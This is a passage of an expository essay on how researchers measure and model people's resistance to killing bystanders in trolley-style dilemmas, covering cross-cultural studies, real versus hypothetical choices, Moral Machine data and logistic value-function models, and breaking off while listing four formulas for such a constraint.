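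The second experiment crossed force with intention, and its results are less clear. Bago and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. They counted anything above 10 as strong evidence. For the interaction between force and intention in the trolley dilemma, the Bayes factor was about 150 billion in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern. Force lowered Western ratings by 1.23 points more when the plan required using the victim than when it didn't. The difference was 1.00 in the Southern cluster and close to zero in the Eastern.

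Bago and colleagues had too few Eastern respondents to conclude that this group treats force and intention separately. They had calculated that they needed 1,800 participants per cluster, but after exclusions they had 323 in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern. When they included everyone, they found strong evidence of an interaction between force and intention for the trolley in all three clusters. The results for the speedboat version remained inconclusive outside the West, where more participants had found the dilemmas confusing (19% in the Eastern cluster, against 9% in the Western). Modellers therefore have good grounds for including the interaction when they use Western data, but with other data they should compare the fit with and without it.

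Bago and colleagues also report strong evidence in every cluster that intention matters even without force. But they measured this by comparing the ordinary switch with a switch that drops a man from the footbridge. These cases differ both in whether the plan needs the victim and in whether the agent brings the victim to the threat, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of intention. Awad and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing the switch with the loop. In all 42 countries, the switch was the most acceptable, followed by the loop and then the footbridge.

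The willingness to sacrifice anyone at all varies much more. One correlate is *relational mobility*, the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries for which Awad and colleagues had a measure of it, it correlated with accepting the sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. They suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices look untrustworthy, and that this harms them more where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of what researchers model as a constraint may be concern for one's reputation. But the evidence is only a correlation across countries, and Asian countries account for most of it.

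*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) compared 94 English with 94 Chinese participants, who rated how likely they would be to act, from 0 to 100%. Both groups were more willing to throw the switch than to push. The Chinese participants were less willing than the English to throw the switch, but the two groups did not differ reliably in their willingness to push. The samples were small, and the Chinese participants were on average 13 years younger. But the paper cites a much larger earlier survey with a similar pattern, in which 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese respondents would throw the switch, while 39% of Americans and 22% of Chinese respondents would push.

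This evidence suggests that culture affects responses to the switch more than responses to the footbridge. Awad and colleagues' data partly conflict with this. The difference between the switch and the loop was about the same in every country, while the difference between the loop and the footbridge varied considerably. Both results could be true, since a comparison of two countries may miss variation among the other 40. Awad and colleagues also warn against using the United States and China to represent West and East, because the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice the one person and China is among the Eastern countries least willing.

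Small-scale societies also differ in how readily they accept utilitarian answers. *Beyond Trolleyology* found that indigenous participants from a remote valley in Papua had a weaker preference for these answers than Canadians did, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of them among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. It is therefore reasonable to build the order of the cases into a model for any population, but to estimate the overall level of resistance separately for each one.

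### Lower stakes and real choices

Researchers cannot run a trolley experiment with real deaths, so those who want to observe behaviour have to lower the stakes. But a constraint on killing may not appear in an experiment where nobody dies.

Jiang and Harvey gave each participant a version in which the train would kill anyone it hit and another in which it would injure them severely but without life-changing consequences. They expected people to be more reluctant to act when the victim would die, but found no evidence of this in either country. The difference between the switch and the footbridge remained. If people object to pushing a man whether it kills or injures him, a milder harm can reveal at least part of the same resistance, although participants in this study only imagined the injuries.

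Virtual reality falls between a written dilemma and a real one. Participants see the trolley coming and have to respond, but they know that nobody will get hurt. In one study that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 70% sacrificed the man on a virtual footbridge, whereas only 20% endorsed doing so in a questionnaire. Other studies found smaller differences, such as 43% against 31%, and one found 95% against 76% for the switch. People are consistently more willing to sacrifice someone when they act in a simulation than when they answer a written question. Written dilemmas may exaggerate the resistance, or people in simulations may behave as they do in video games.

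Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, presented students with a dilemma involving live mice. Each student entered a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students from the same pool only read about the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it.

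So the people facing real cages were about half as likely to refuse. A common theory in moral psychology attributes refusals to emotion and sacrifices to deliberate reasoning, which predicts more refusals when the mouse is real. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge their own inclinations because they have no experience of such situations, or answer hypothetical questions partly to look virtuous.

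All the students also rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate the sacrifices were in ten written dilemmas about human victims. Each extra point roughly doubled the odds that a student would say they would shock the hypothetical mouse. Among the students with real mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of shocking by only 1.35, which is compatible with no relationship. However, students who favoured sacrifice on paper had fewer doubts and less discomfort about their decision in the laboratory.

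These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that hypothetical answers have "little predictive value for actual behavior". Finding a relationship in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. The published test statistics imply that the gap between the two estimates is slightly smaller than its standard error, so the data don't establish that written dilemmas predict hypothetical choices better than real ones. Timing may also have strengthened the relationship in the hypothetical group, because they answered the mouse question straight after the ten dilemmas, when it was easy to be consistent. The others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later.

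Using mice creates a more basic problem for studying a constraint on killing bystanders, because someone with firm views about the rights of persons may have no such views about rodents. The button also redirected an existing threat, as the trolley switch does, so most deontologists would not forbid what the 84% who pressed it did, even if the victims were human.

Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared hypothetical and real versions before the mouse study. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had also compared real and imagined harm in *What we say and what we do*, and found people more willing to hurt someone for money when the money and the pain were real. Selfishness explains that result but not the mouse study's, because the students gained nothing by pressing the button.

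In Bostyn's next experiment, described in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), 438 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful electric shock or to shock a third person instead. All three were working with the experimenters, but this time the shocks were real. A later version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, adds a second study, for a total of 794 participants. Bostyn explains in his essay for a general audience, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, that participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. To redirect the shock, a participant would go over to the third person, make eye contact and push a button attached to that person's shoulder.

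This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". A model that closely fits people's written answers could therefore still predict poorly what they would do.

How people physically carried out the act also mattered less than the written dilemmas would suggest. In the first study, whether participants had to act on the third person up close or could do it from a distance made no significant difference to their choices. Similarly, Pucci and Gagliardi found that people in virtual reality were about as willing to sacrifice the man on the footbridge with a pushing movement as with a different gesture. These results do not overturn the effect of personal force that Bago and colleagues found around the world, since pressing a button on someone's shoulder is different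 from shoving him to his death. But they do suggest caution about using a large weight on force, estimated from ratings of stories, to predict what people will do.

Participants' stated reasons may be the most useful part of the experiment for a modeller, because a dataset of choices would record everyone who refused to redirect the shock identically. Some participants said that one person suffering was better than two, and others said that they would not actively harm anyone, as the utilitarian and deontological labels would suggest. But one participant spared the third person because the pair "have each other" and the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. That is a judgement about how bad the suffering would be, which a utilitarian could accept as a reason for refusing. Another participant who refused said that fate had decided who sat where and that they did not want to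 be responsible for choosing the victim.

Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. This is possible even though two thirds did not switch, if the same option was the majority choice both times. The number of people at risk had not changed, but some of them had now already suffered. A researcher who shows the same victims repeatedly is therefore measuring concern for fairness over time as well as resistance to harming a bystander, and should either use new victims each time or include the victims' history in the model.

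Shocking one person to spare two also brings a much smaller benefit than killing one person to save five. Someone who would break a constraint to save five lives might keep it when the net gain is sparing one person brief pain. The shock experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how large a benefit people would require before they would kill.

### Signs of a poor design

**Order effects.** People who have just refused to push a man off a bridge may want to be consistent when they come to the switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that respondents, including professional philosophers, judged pushing and switching more alike when the push came first. If everybody in a study sees the switch first, the difference between the cases partly reflects that order. Awad and colleagues randomised the order of their three cases. This stops the order from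 favouring one case on average, but a person's earlier answers can still influence later ones. The cleanest check is to compare only each person's first answer, which requires a larger sample because each person contributes one answer instead of three.

The order of questions within a case can also affect the answers. Jiang and Harvey always asked how many people out of 100 would find the action acceptable before asking whether the participant would do it. They thought this order was unlikely to have pulled the second answer towards the first, because an earlier study with the same order had produced the opposite pattern. Randomising the order would have tested this more directly.

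*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports a common complaint that trolley cases resemble nothing in everyday life and are hard to take seriously. Disbelief probably affects some cases more than others, because it is easier to believe that a switch could divert a trolley than that a man's body could stop one. This matters because comparing the cases cancels out only disbelief that affects them equally.

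A respondent's doubt that the large man's body would stop the trolley can change which choice minimizes expected deaths. Suppose she thinks it has a probability *p* of doing so. If the agent pushes him, he dies for certain and the five die with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected number of deaths is 1 + 5(1 − *p*). If the agent does nothing, five die. Pushing therefore saves an expected 5*p* − 1 lives, which is positive only when *p* is above one fifth. The expected benefit is four lives at *p* = 1, as the story intends, but only one and a half at *p* = 0.5. If she cared only about the number of deaths and thought the chance was one in ten, she would refuse to push. A researcher who fitted a model with *p* = 1 would mistake her refusal for a moral constraint against killing.

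People who are told that an outcome is certain may not believe it. Greene and colleagues asked their respondents what they would really expect to happen, to check whether these expectations explained the answers. Other researchers can do the same, or choose cases that are about equally believable. The cases of a man on the loop and a man in front of a heavy object are fairly well matched in believability, though respondents still have to accept that a man could stop the trolley in the first version.

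Real experiments need a similar check. The students with the mice were on average 55% sure that the machine would not deliver any shocks, although only 12 were completely sure. Bostyn and colleagues found that neither excluding those 12 nor accounting for each student's level of doubt changed the results. Most of the students also reported considerable discomfort, which they would have had little reason to feel if they were confident that the shocks were fake. Still, for many of them the decision was closer to a gamble on whether any mice would suffer than to a choice between five certain shocks and one.

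A study that uses only the footbridge dilemma cannot show which constraint the people who refuse to push accept, or whether the people who push care about the greater good in general. Bago and colleagues examined the second question by comparing dilemma ratings with a questionnaire that separately measures two parts of utilitarian thinking. The ratings correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Accepting the sacrifice is therefore mostly a sign of willingness to harm and is weak evidence of impartial concern.

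A weight fitted to one story may not carry over to another with the same structure. In the Western cluster, the extra effect of force when the plan needed the victim was 1.23 points for the trolley and 0.64 for the speedboat. Bago and colleagues don't know why the effect was about half as large for the speedboat. People may have found the speedboat less upsetting, or the order in which they read the two dilemmas may have affected their answers. Until the cause is known, a modeller should fit several stories together and hold out at least one to test whether the fitted weights predict what people will accept in a new story.

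## Writing the constraint into a value function and fitting it

A single dilemma isn't enough to estimate how strongly people resist killing a bystander. Suppose most respondents would turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. They might value each life highly and strongly dislike intervening, or they might care only mildly about both, and the percentage who would turn the trolley could be the same. To distinguish these cases, a modeller needs many dilemmas in which the number of lives varies independently of whether saving them requires intervening.

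### The Moral Machine data

The largest dataset of this kind is about self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors to a website, the Moral Machine, in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor sees pictures of a car whose brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill one group, and if it swerves, it will kill another. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. (The 42-country data on the switch, the loop and the footbridge came from a separate part of the same website.)

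The groups contain one to five characters of 20 kinds, including girls, old men, pregnant women, doctors, athletes, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. A session has 13 dilemmas. Ten put equal numbers on each side and compare humans with pets, young with old, women with men, fit people with large people, or higher-status people with lower-status people. Two more compare a group with the same group plus at least one extra character, and the last is random. The website also randomly chooses which group stands in the car's path, so a modeller can separate a dislike of swerving from a preference for the people whom swerving would save.

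Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference in the probability of being spared. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The preference for inaction was only 6 points, among the weakest of the nine studied. Since respondents had to choose one outcome, this means they kept the car on course about 53% of the time and made it swerve about 47%.

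The 6-point figure depends partly on the design. The two groups nearly always differed in some obvious way, such as sex, age or number, so respondents could base their choice on something besides the car's path. Awad and colleagues say in their supplement that adding dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would roughly halve most of the effects of character type and increase the effect of inaction. As in the 42-country data, the respondents were volunteers and mostly young men.

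### Building the value function

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used these data to model what they call "a resistance to intervening and thus killing bystanders". They kept the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. (A journal published the paper in 2020.)

Their "Utilitarian" model gives each side of the road a value by adding up the characters on it:

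$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i l_i$$

Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side, and $u_i$ is the weight given to each one. If a girl has a weight of 1 and an old man 0.4, a side with two girls and an old man has a value of 2.4.

This is looser than the utilitarian account, in which everyone counts equally, because a doctor can count for more than a homeless person. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier conference paper, also tested stricter versions on a somewhat smaller part of the data. A model that gave every character the same weight predicted 57.1% of choices. A model with one weight for all humans and another for all animals predicted 63.0%, and one with a separate weight for each type of character predicted 73.2%.

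The 57.1% score reflects the selection of dilemmas as well as people's departure from utilitarianism. Guessing would score 50%, and a model that counts everyone equally can do no better than chance when both sides have equal numbers, as they do in most of the dilemmas. If the model predicted half of choices in ten dilemmas out of 13 and four fifths in the other three, it would score about 57%.

The "Deontological" model ignores who is on each side and how many of them there are. It uses only rules:

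$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

The feature $f_m$ is 1 if rule $m$ applies to that side and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_m$ is the rule's strength. Agrawal and colleagues included two rules. One, an intervention penalty, lowers a side's value if the car must swerve to save it. The other lowers a side's value if its pedestrians are crossing illegally, on the theory that people who knowingly break the law waive some of their right to protection.

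The "Hybrid" model adds the two sums together:

$$v_{\text{hybrid}} = v_{\text{utilitarian}} + v_{\text{deontological}}$$

The model has 22 weights, one for each of the 20 character types and one for each of the two rules. The penalty is a fixed amount, so enough extra lives can always outweigh it. This is one of several forms a constraint could take.

People who face the same dilemma don't all give the same answer, so the model has to turn values into probabilities. Agrawal and colleagues used the *softmax* rule:

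$$P(\text{save left}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}} + e^{v_{\text{right}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_{\text{left}} - v_{\text{right}})}}$$

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two values. If they are equal, the model predicts that half of respondents will save each side. If one side's value is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73% will save that side, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88%.

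The right-hand form is the equation for *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. Fitting it starts with the difference between the two sides on every feature, such as one more girl on the left or a swerve needed to save those on the right. The computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

These weights have no natural unit. If respondents clicked more carelessly, all the weights would shrink towards zero, even if nobody's values had changed. The ratio between two weights is therefore easier to interpret than either weight alone. For example, if the penalty for swerving is 0.3 and the value of a life is 0.6, the penalty equals the value of half a life.

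### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each person has a weight of $u = 0.7$ and the intervention penalty is $\lambda = -0.3$. A car is heading towards five people and can swerve towards one.

- The side with five people has a value of 5 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 3.2, because saving them requires a swerve.
- The side with one person has a value of 0.7.
- The difference is 2.5, so the predicted probability of swerving is $1/(1 + e^{-2.5})$, or 0.92.

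Without the penalty, the difference would be 2.8 and the probability 0.94. The penalty equals 0.43 of a life (0.3/0.7), so it has very little effect when four extra lives are at stake.

If only 30% of people act, as in a case that people resist about as strongly as the footbridge, the difference is $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or about −0.85. The four extra lives contribute 2.8, so λ must be about −3.65. This penalty equals the value of 5.2 lives and is about 12 times the original.

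| People saved by acting, with one killed | No penalty | λ = −0.3 | λ = −3.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 3% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% | 5% |
| 5 | 94% | 92% | 30% |
| 10 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 93% |

The small penalty lowers the predicted share by seven points when the numbers are equal, but by only two points when they are five against one. A researcher who expects a weak resistance should therefore include plenty of close choices. They are less useful for measuring a strong resistance, because hardly anyone would act in them.

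By the same arithmetic, one dilemma is sometimes enough to estimate the penalty. In the 42-country data, 51% would push the man off the footbridge. When about half of people act, the penalty must roughly cancel the net gain, so it is worth about four lives whatever the value of $u$. At the switch, 81% would act. We can't estimate the penalty from that percentage alone, because it is worth 1.9 lives if $u$ is 0.7 but nothing if $u$ is 0.35.

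The weights in the example are invented but realistic. Agrawal and colleagues fitted a comparison model that gave a man a weight of 0.692, an old man 0.263, a girl 1.291 and swerving −0.274. The penalty for swerving is therefore equivalent to about 0.4 of a man, one old man or a fifth of a girl, so a modeller who expresses it in lives needs to specify whose lives. These ratios are rough because the model also contained weights for combinations of features.

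### How well the models predict

Agrawal and colleagues trained each model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. They put all the answers to a dilemma in the same set, so no model was tested on a dilemma it had been trained on. Accuracy is the proportion of individual choices that matched the side to which the model gave the higher probability.

| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
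|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.630 |
| Utilitarian | 0.719 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 |
| Final choice model | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Empirical upper bound | 0.804 |

No model could reach 100% accuracy, because people disagree about the same dilemma. If 70% of respondents save the girl, the best possible prediction for that dilemma is wrong 30% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the upper bound of 0.804 by predicting the majority's answer to every dilemma, but they calculated the majority from the same answers they were predicting. This method would always be right about a dilemma that only one person answered, so the real upper bound is probably lower than 0.804.

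Adding the two rules to the Utilitarian model raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, but not all of that gain should be attributed to the resistance to killing bystanders. A model with only an intervention penalty would always predict that people keep the car on course, and would be right about 53% of the time if the overall figure holds for these dilemmas. The Deontological model reached 63%, so most of its success probably came from the rule about crossing illegally. The comparison model's weights, 0.950 for the crossing signal and −0.274 for swerving, also suggest this.

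### Finding what the model leaves out

The neural network in the table has more than 3,000 adjustable weights. It received the same facts about each dilemma as the Hybrid model, but could combine them in any way that improved its predictions. It did worse than the choice models with small samples and, in the conference paper, overtook them only with more than about 100,000 decisions, far more than a laboratory experiment usually collects.

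The network predicted better than the Hybrid model, which meant that the Hybrid model was missing something systematic, but it's hard to tell what from a network with thousands of weights. Agrawal and colleagues looked for the dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added it to the choice model as a new feature. They repeated this until the choice model predicted almost as well as the network. They call the method *scientific regret minimization* because it focuses on errors that a better model would have avoided.

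The more obvious method is to look for the biggest gaps between the choice model and the data. To see the problem with this, let $f(x)$ be the true average answer to dilemma $x$, $g(x)$ the choice model's prediction, and $y$ the recorded answer, which differs from $f(x)$ by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Then the average squared gap is:

$$E[(y - g(x))^2] = E[(f(x) - g(x))^2] + \sigma^2$$

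The modeller can fix only the first part. Among millions of dilemmas, some will have extreme noise, and these will top any list of the largest gaps. Comparing the choice model with the network removes the noise but introduces the network's own errors, so it is worthwhile when those errors are small enough. Nobody can observe $f(x)$, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough data once the network predicted better than the choice model.

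The largest gap between predicted and actual choices in the Moral Machine data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. Over 99% of 649 respondents let it kill the people, compared with between 11% and 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. The choice model and the network both predicted less than 17%. Agrawal and colleagues treated the result as noise, but chance is very unlikely to produce it from 649 independent respondents, so something probably went wrong in collecting the answers. Either way, trying to model the result would have been a waste of time.

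The choice model's disagreements with the network were more useful. In one dilemma from the conference paper, the car is heading towards a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. Most respondents (78%) saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted only 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat. The remedy was to add a rule favouring humans whenever one side has only humans and the other only animals.

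The choice model had a similar problem with age. Two thirds of respondents made the car swerve to save a girl who was crossing illegally, killing an old woman who was crossing legally. The model predicted that only 36% would. Agrawal and colleagues added features for all six kinds of comparison that the website deliberately created, which raised accuracy from 0.756 to 0.760. Later rounds added narrower comparisons, such as doctors against other people, and combinations of these comparisons with the crossing signal and the car's path. These raised accuracy to 0.768.

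They also tried an automatic search that started with every combination of two or three of the original features and discarded those that made no clear difference. It ended with 181 features and an accuracy of 0.758, lower than with the six comparisons added by hand. Such a search can't find a feature like "everyone on this side is young and everyone on that side is old" because the feature depends on too many characters at once. But adding features by hand is slow and leaves room for the modeller's preconceptions, since a person has to notice each pattern and name it. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a way to automate core parts of this work.

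Patterns that researchers find by searching a large dataset may be accidents of that dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested three of them in new experiments, with predictions that they registered in advance and 2,086 recruits from an online labour market:

- **Criminals:** respondents choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 9 to 24 percentage points less often than other humans. This held in all 18 comparisons.
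- **Children crossing illegally:** in the original data, respondents were more lenient towards children on their own than towards children with an adult. When a car was heading towards a boy, for example, they saved him 64% of the time if he was alone and 52% if he was with a man. Agrawal and colleagues report that three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant. But the table in their supplement has the differences in the opposite direction, with 64% for the boy alone and 71% for the boy with a man. Either the columns have the wrong labels or the effect did not replicate.
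- **Roads with no signal:** respondents treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally when there was no crossing signal. They gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt. All eight predictions held.

### Why the swerve weight changes

The Hybrid model subtracts the same amount for swerving in every dilemma. The conference paper had already reported that this was wrong, because the car's path mattered more in some types of dilemma than in others.

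The supplement to the later paper contains enough of the original data to show how large the differences are. In choices between one man and one woman with no crossing signal, 81% of respondents saved the woman when the car was heading towards the man, and 51% saved her when it was heading towards her. Under the softmax rule, these percentages correspond to value differences of 1.45 and 0.04. The preference for the woman is the same in both cases, but the penalty adds to the first difference, where the car spares her by staying on course, and subtracts from the second. The penalty is therefore half the gap between the two values, or about 0.7. The other rows use the same calculation.

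| Who was saved, and over whom | Share saving them when the car could stay on course | Share saving them when it had to swerve | Implied penalty for swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male athlete over large man | 82% | 45% | 0.9 |
| Woman over man | 81% | 51% | 0.7 |
| Boy over old man | 93% | 83% | 0.5 |
| Man over dog | 83% | 79% | 0.1 |

Having to swerve mattered far more in a choice between an athlete and a large man than in a choice between a man and a dog. Such differences aren't just a ceiling effect, in which percentages near 100 have little room to move, because the softmax rule already allows for that. A single fitted penalty is an average over the types of dilemma in the dataset, so its size depends on their mix.

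The final model deals with this by giving each type of dilemma its own adjustments, which brings it to about 200 weights. Reading one of them alone can be badly misleading. Most of the preference for humans appears elsewhere in the table, so the weight on a dog (0.333) can be almost the same as a man's (0.339) and higher than a homeless person's (0.208) without implying that respondents valued dogs above homeless people.

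To predict what happens when a car with no crossing signal ahead is heading towards a man and could hit a dog instead, one has to add up every weight that applies:

- the man minus the dog: 0.339 − 0.333 = 0.006
- the general rule favouring humans over animals: 1.034
- the general weight on swerving: −0.427
- the adjustment when the car is heading towards humans in this type of dilemma: 0.828

The total is 1.441, so the model predicts that 81% will save the man, and in the data 79% did. If the car is heading towards the dog instead, the total is 1.674, which gives 84%, against 83% in the data. The model's effective penalty for swerving in such a dilemma is half the difference between the totals, or about 0.12. The −0.427 alone would overstate this penalty by a factor of more than three.

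Another reason not to interpret these weights separately is that some of the features are redundant. The model has one feature for cars heading towards humans and another for cars heading towards animals. The general rule favouring humans equals the first feature minus the second, so it adds no information. Many different sets of weights would therefore give identical predictions, and the fitting software returns only one of them. The published weights have the same relationship (1.034 is 0.828 minus −0.207, apart from rounding), as do those for young against old and for more lives against fewer. Agrawal and colleagues describe the final model as "entirely interpretable", but this is true only of its combined predictions.

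### What the swerve weight measures

The implied penalty for killing a man to save a woman differs from the one for killing an old man to save a boy. This makes it harder to interpret a negative weight on swerving as a moral constraint against killing the person in the other lane, because a constraint of fixed strength should count equally in both choices.

One possible explanation is that people use inaction to avoid choosing between victims. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine hides a desire for equal treatment because it forces people to pick a side. When they asked whether cars should save men or women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose treating both equally when that option was added. Awad and colleagues replied that equal treatment looked more attractive because it was the only option that didn't mention killing.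 Bigman and Gray's second study used more neutral wording, and 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

Treating people equally doesn't settle which way the car should go. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, offered respondents three impartial rules: choosing at random, alternating, and not intervening. Their results suggest that respondents mainly prefer impartiality and find inaction the most attractive way to achieve it. A Moral Machine respondent who didn't want sex or fitness to decide who dies could always keep the car on course. This would explain why the penalty for swerving is large in those comparisons and tiny for a man against a dog, where few people want to be impartial. If so, part of the swerve weight reflects a refusal to discriminate and has little to do with a special objection to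 killing bystanders.

Blame may also contribute. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that, when a road has no signal, respondents start by assuming that the pedestrian in the car's path is at fault. A respondent who assumes this would keep the car on course, even if she has no objection to swerving itself, because she thinks that pedestrian has a weaker claim to protection.

Awad and colleagues' reply contains further evidence that few respondents regarded inaction as important in itself. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine preferences. Among the 585,531 who moved at least one slider, the most common position for intervention was the midpoint, which expresses no preference. It would be surprising if many of them held a strict rule against swerving and then put the slider in the middle, although the sliders started near each visitor's estimated preference and, as the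 research on justifications found, people may not know what influences them.

Even if the whole penalty were moral, it would measure only a narrow part of the resistance. In the Moral Machine, the car never needs to hit anyone to save the others, so the data contain no case of killing as a means, such as the push from the footbridge. Swerving is closer to turning the trolley, which most deontologists permit. A small swerve weight is therefore compatible with a very strong constraint against using people, and a modeller can't apply the −0.3 from these data to the footbridge.

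The agent's role is also unclear. The conference paper describes the penalty as a preference for allowing harm over doing harm. But a car that stays on course still runs somebody over, like Foot's tram driver, so that distinction may not apply to it. It would apply if respondents thought of themselves as bystanders at a switch. The question on the website was what the car should do, which doesn't show how respondents saw their role.

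The word "deontological" causes further confusion. Agrawal and colleagues use it for any moral rule that is independent of an action's consequences, and apply it to all six of their added comparisons, including one that favours the young over the old. Few deontologists would accept that rule, since they tend to think that an old man has the same right not to be killed as a boy. In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving said that cars should make no distinctions based on age. A utilitarian, however, could defend favouring the young because they have more years left to live.

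Another of the six comparisons favours the side with more lives, which is the most utilitarian preference in the dataset. It counts as deontological in the model only because it enters as a rule instead of through the sum of the characters' weights. The final model improves on the Hybrid model, but this isn't evidence that people are more deontological than the Hybrid model implied.

### Different people, different weights

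All the models so far use the same weights for everybody. Such a model can fit the average well without describing any individual. In the worked example, a penalty of −3.65 meant that 30% of people would kill one person to save five. The model would predict the same percentage if 30% of people always acted and 70% never did. But if ten people were in danger instead of five, the model would predict that 93% would act, while the share in the divided population would still be 30%.

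Giving each person a separate set of weights would solve this if each person answered hundreds of dilemmas, but a Moral Machine session has only 13. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) dealt with this shortage partly by describing characters through shared features, which reduced the number of weights. An old woman, for instance, is described as old and female, so choices about old men also help to predict choices about her. The value of each outcome is the weighted sum of its features, and the probability of swerving depends on the difference between the two values, as in the softmax rule.

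They also assumed that the people in a group resemble one another to some extent. Each person's weights $w_i$ come from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The average $w^g$ represents the group's norms. The matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how much the group's members differ on each weight and which weights tend to go together. If people who care especially about babies also care especially about pregnant women, the model can use a choice about one to predict a choice about the other. When someone has given few answers, her estimated weights stay close to the group's average, and they move away from it as her answers accumulate. Kim and colleagues fitted this kind of model, called a *hierarchical* model, to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents and found noticeable differences between them.

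To test the method, they drew groups of 4 to 128 people from a pool of 10,000 respondents and used each person's first eight answers to predict the other five. The hierarchical model predicted better than a model with the same weights for everybody, so the differences between people were more than noise. It also predicted better than a model that estimated each person's weights separately. Adding respondents didn't improve that model's predictions, because it estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone.

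Kim and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with the time that 1,727 American respondents took to answer. People took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to one half. This is useful evidence because the model had not used response times. It suggests that when the options differ little in value, people find the choice hard as well as disagreeing about it.

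A hierarchical model is useful for studying the resistance to killing bystanders because it can give each person her own intervention penalty. A modeller can then estimate how much the penalty varies, and check whether people with large penalties also have distinctive views about jaywalkers or age. But using a bell-shaped distribution means assuming that most people's penalties are near the average. If one group had no objection to intervening and another would never do it, the model would give many people intermediate penalties that nobody actually had. The modeller should therefore plot the individual estimates, and collect more than 13 answers from each person so that the plot doesn't just reflect the assumed distribution.

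## Choosing between a penalty, a threshold and an absolute ban

Giving each person her own intervention penalty still assumes that saving enough lives would overcome anyone's resistance. Some deontologists accept that enough lives can justify killing a bystander and others deny it, so a modeller who subtracts a penalty has taken a side in a moral dispute before looking at any data.

Data from the Moral Machine may not show whether a modeller has chosen wrongly between a penalty, a threshold and an absolute ban. Groups in the Moral Machine have at most five characters, so swerving never saves more than four extra lives. Someone who always refused to swerve might have swerved to save ten extra lives, or a thousand, or might have refused whatever the number, and her answers would be the same in each case.

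### Four formulas

Suppose an agent can save $n$ people by killing $k$ others. Let $u$ be the value of a life, and let $D$ be the value of acting minus the value of doing nothing. The modeller could write the constraint in at least four ways:

1. With a fixed penalty per act, $D = u(n-k) - \lambda$. The agent pays $\lambda$ once, however many people she kills.
2. With a penalty per person killed, $D = u(n-k) - \lambda k$.
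3. With a threshold, the agent may not act if the net gain $n-k$ is below some number $T$. From $T$ upwards the constraint disappears and $D = u(n-k)$.
4. With an absolute ban, the agent may not act, whatever $n$ is.

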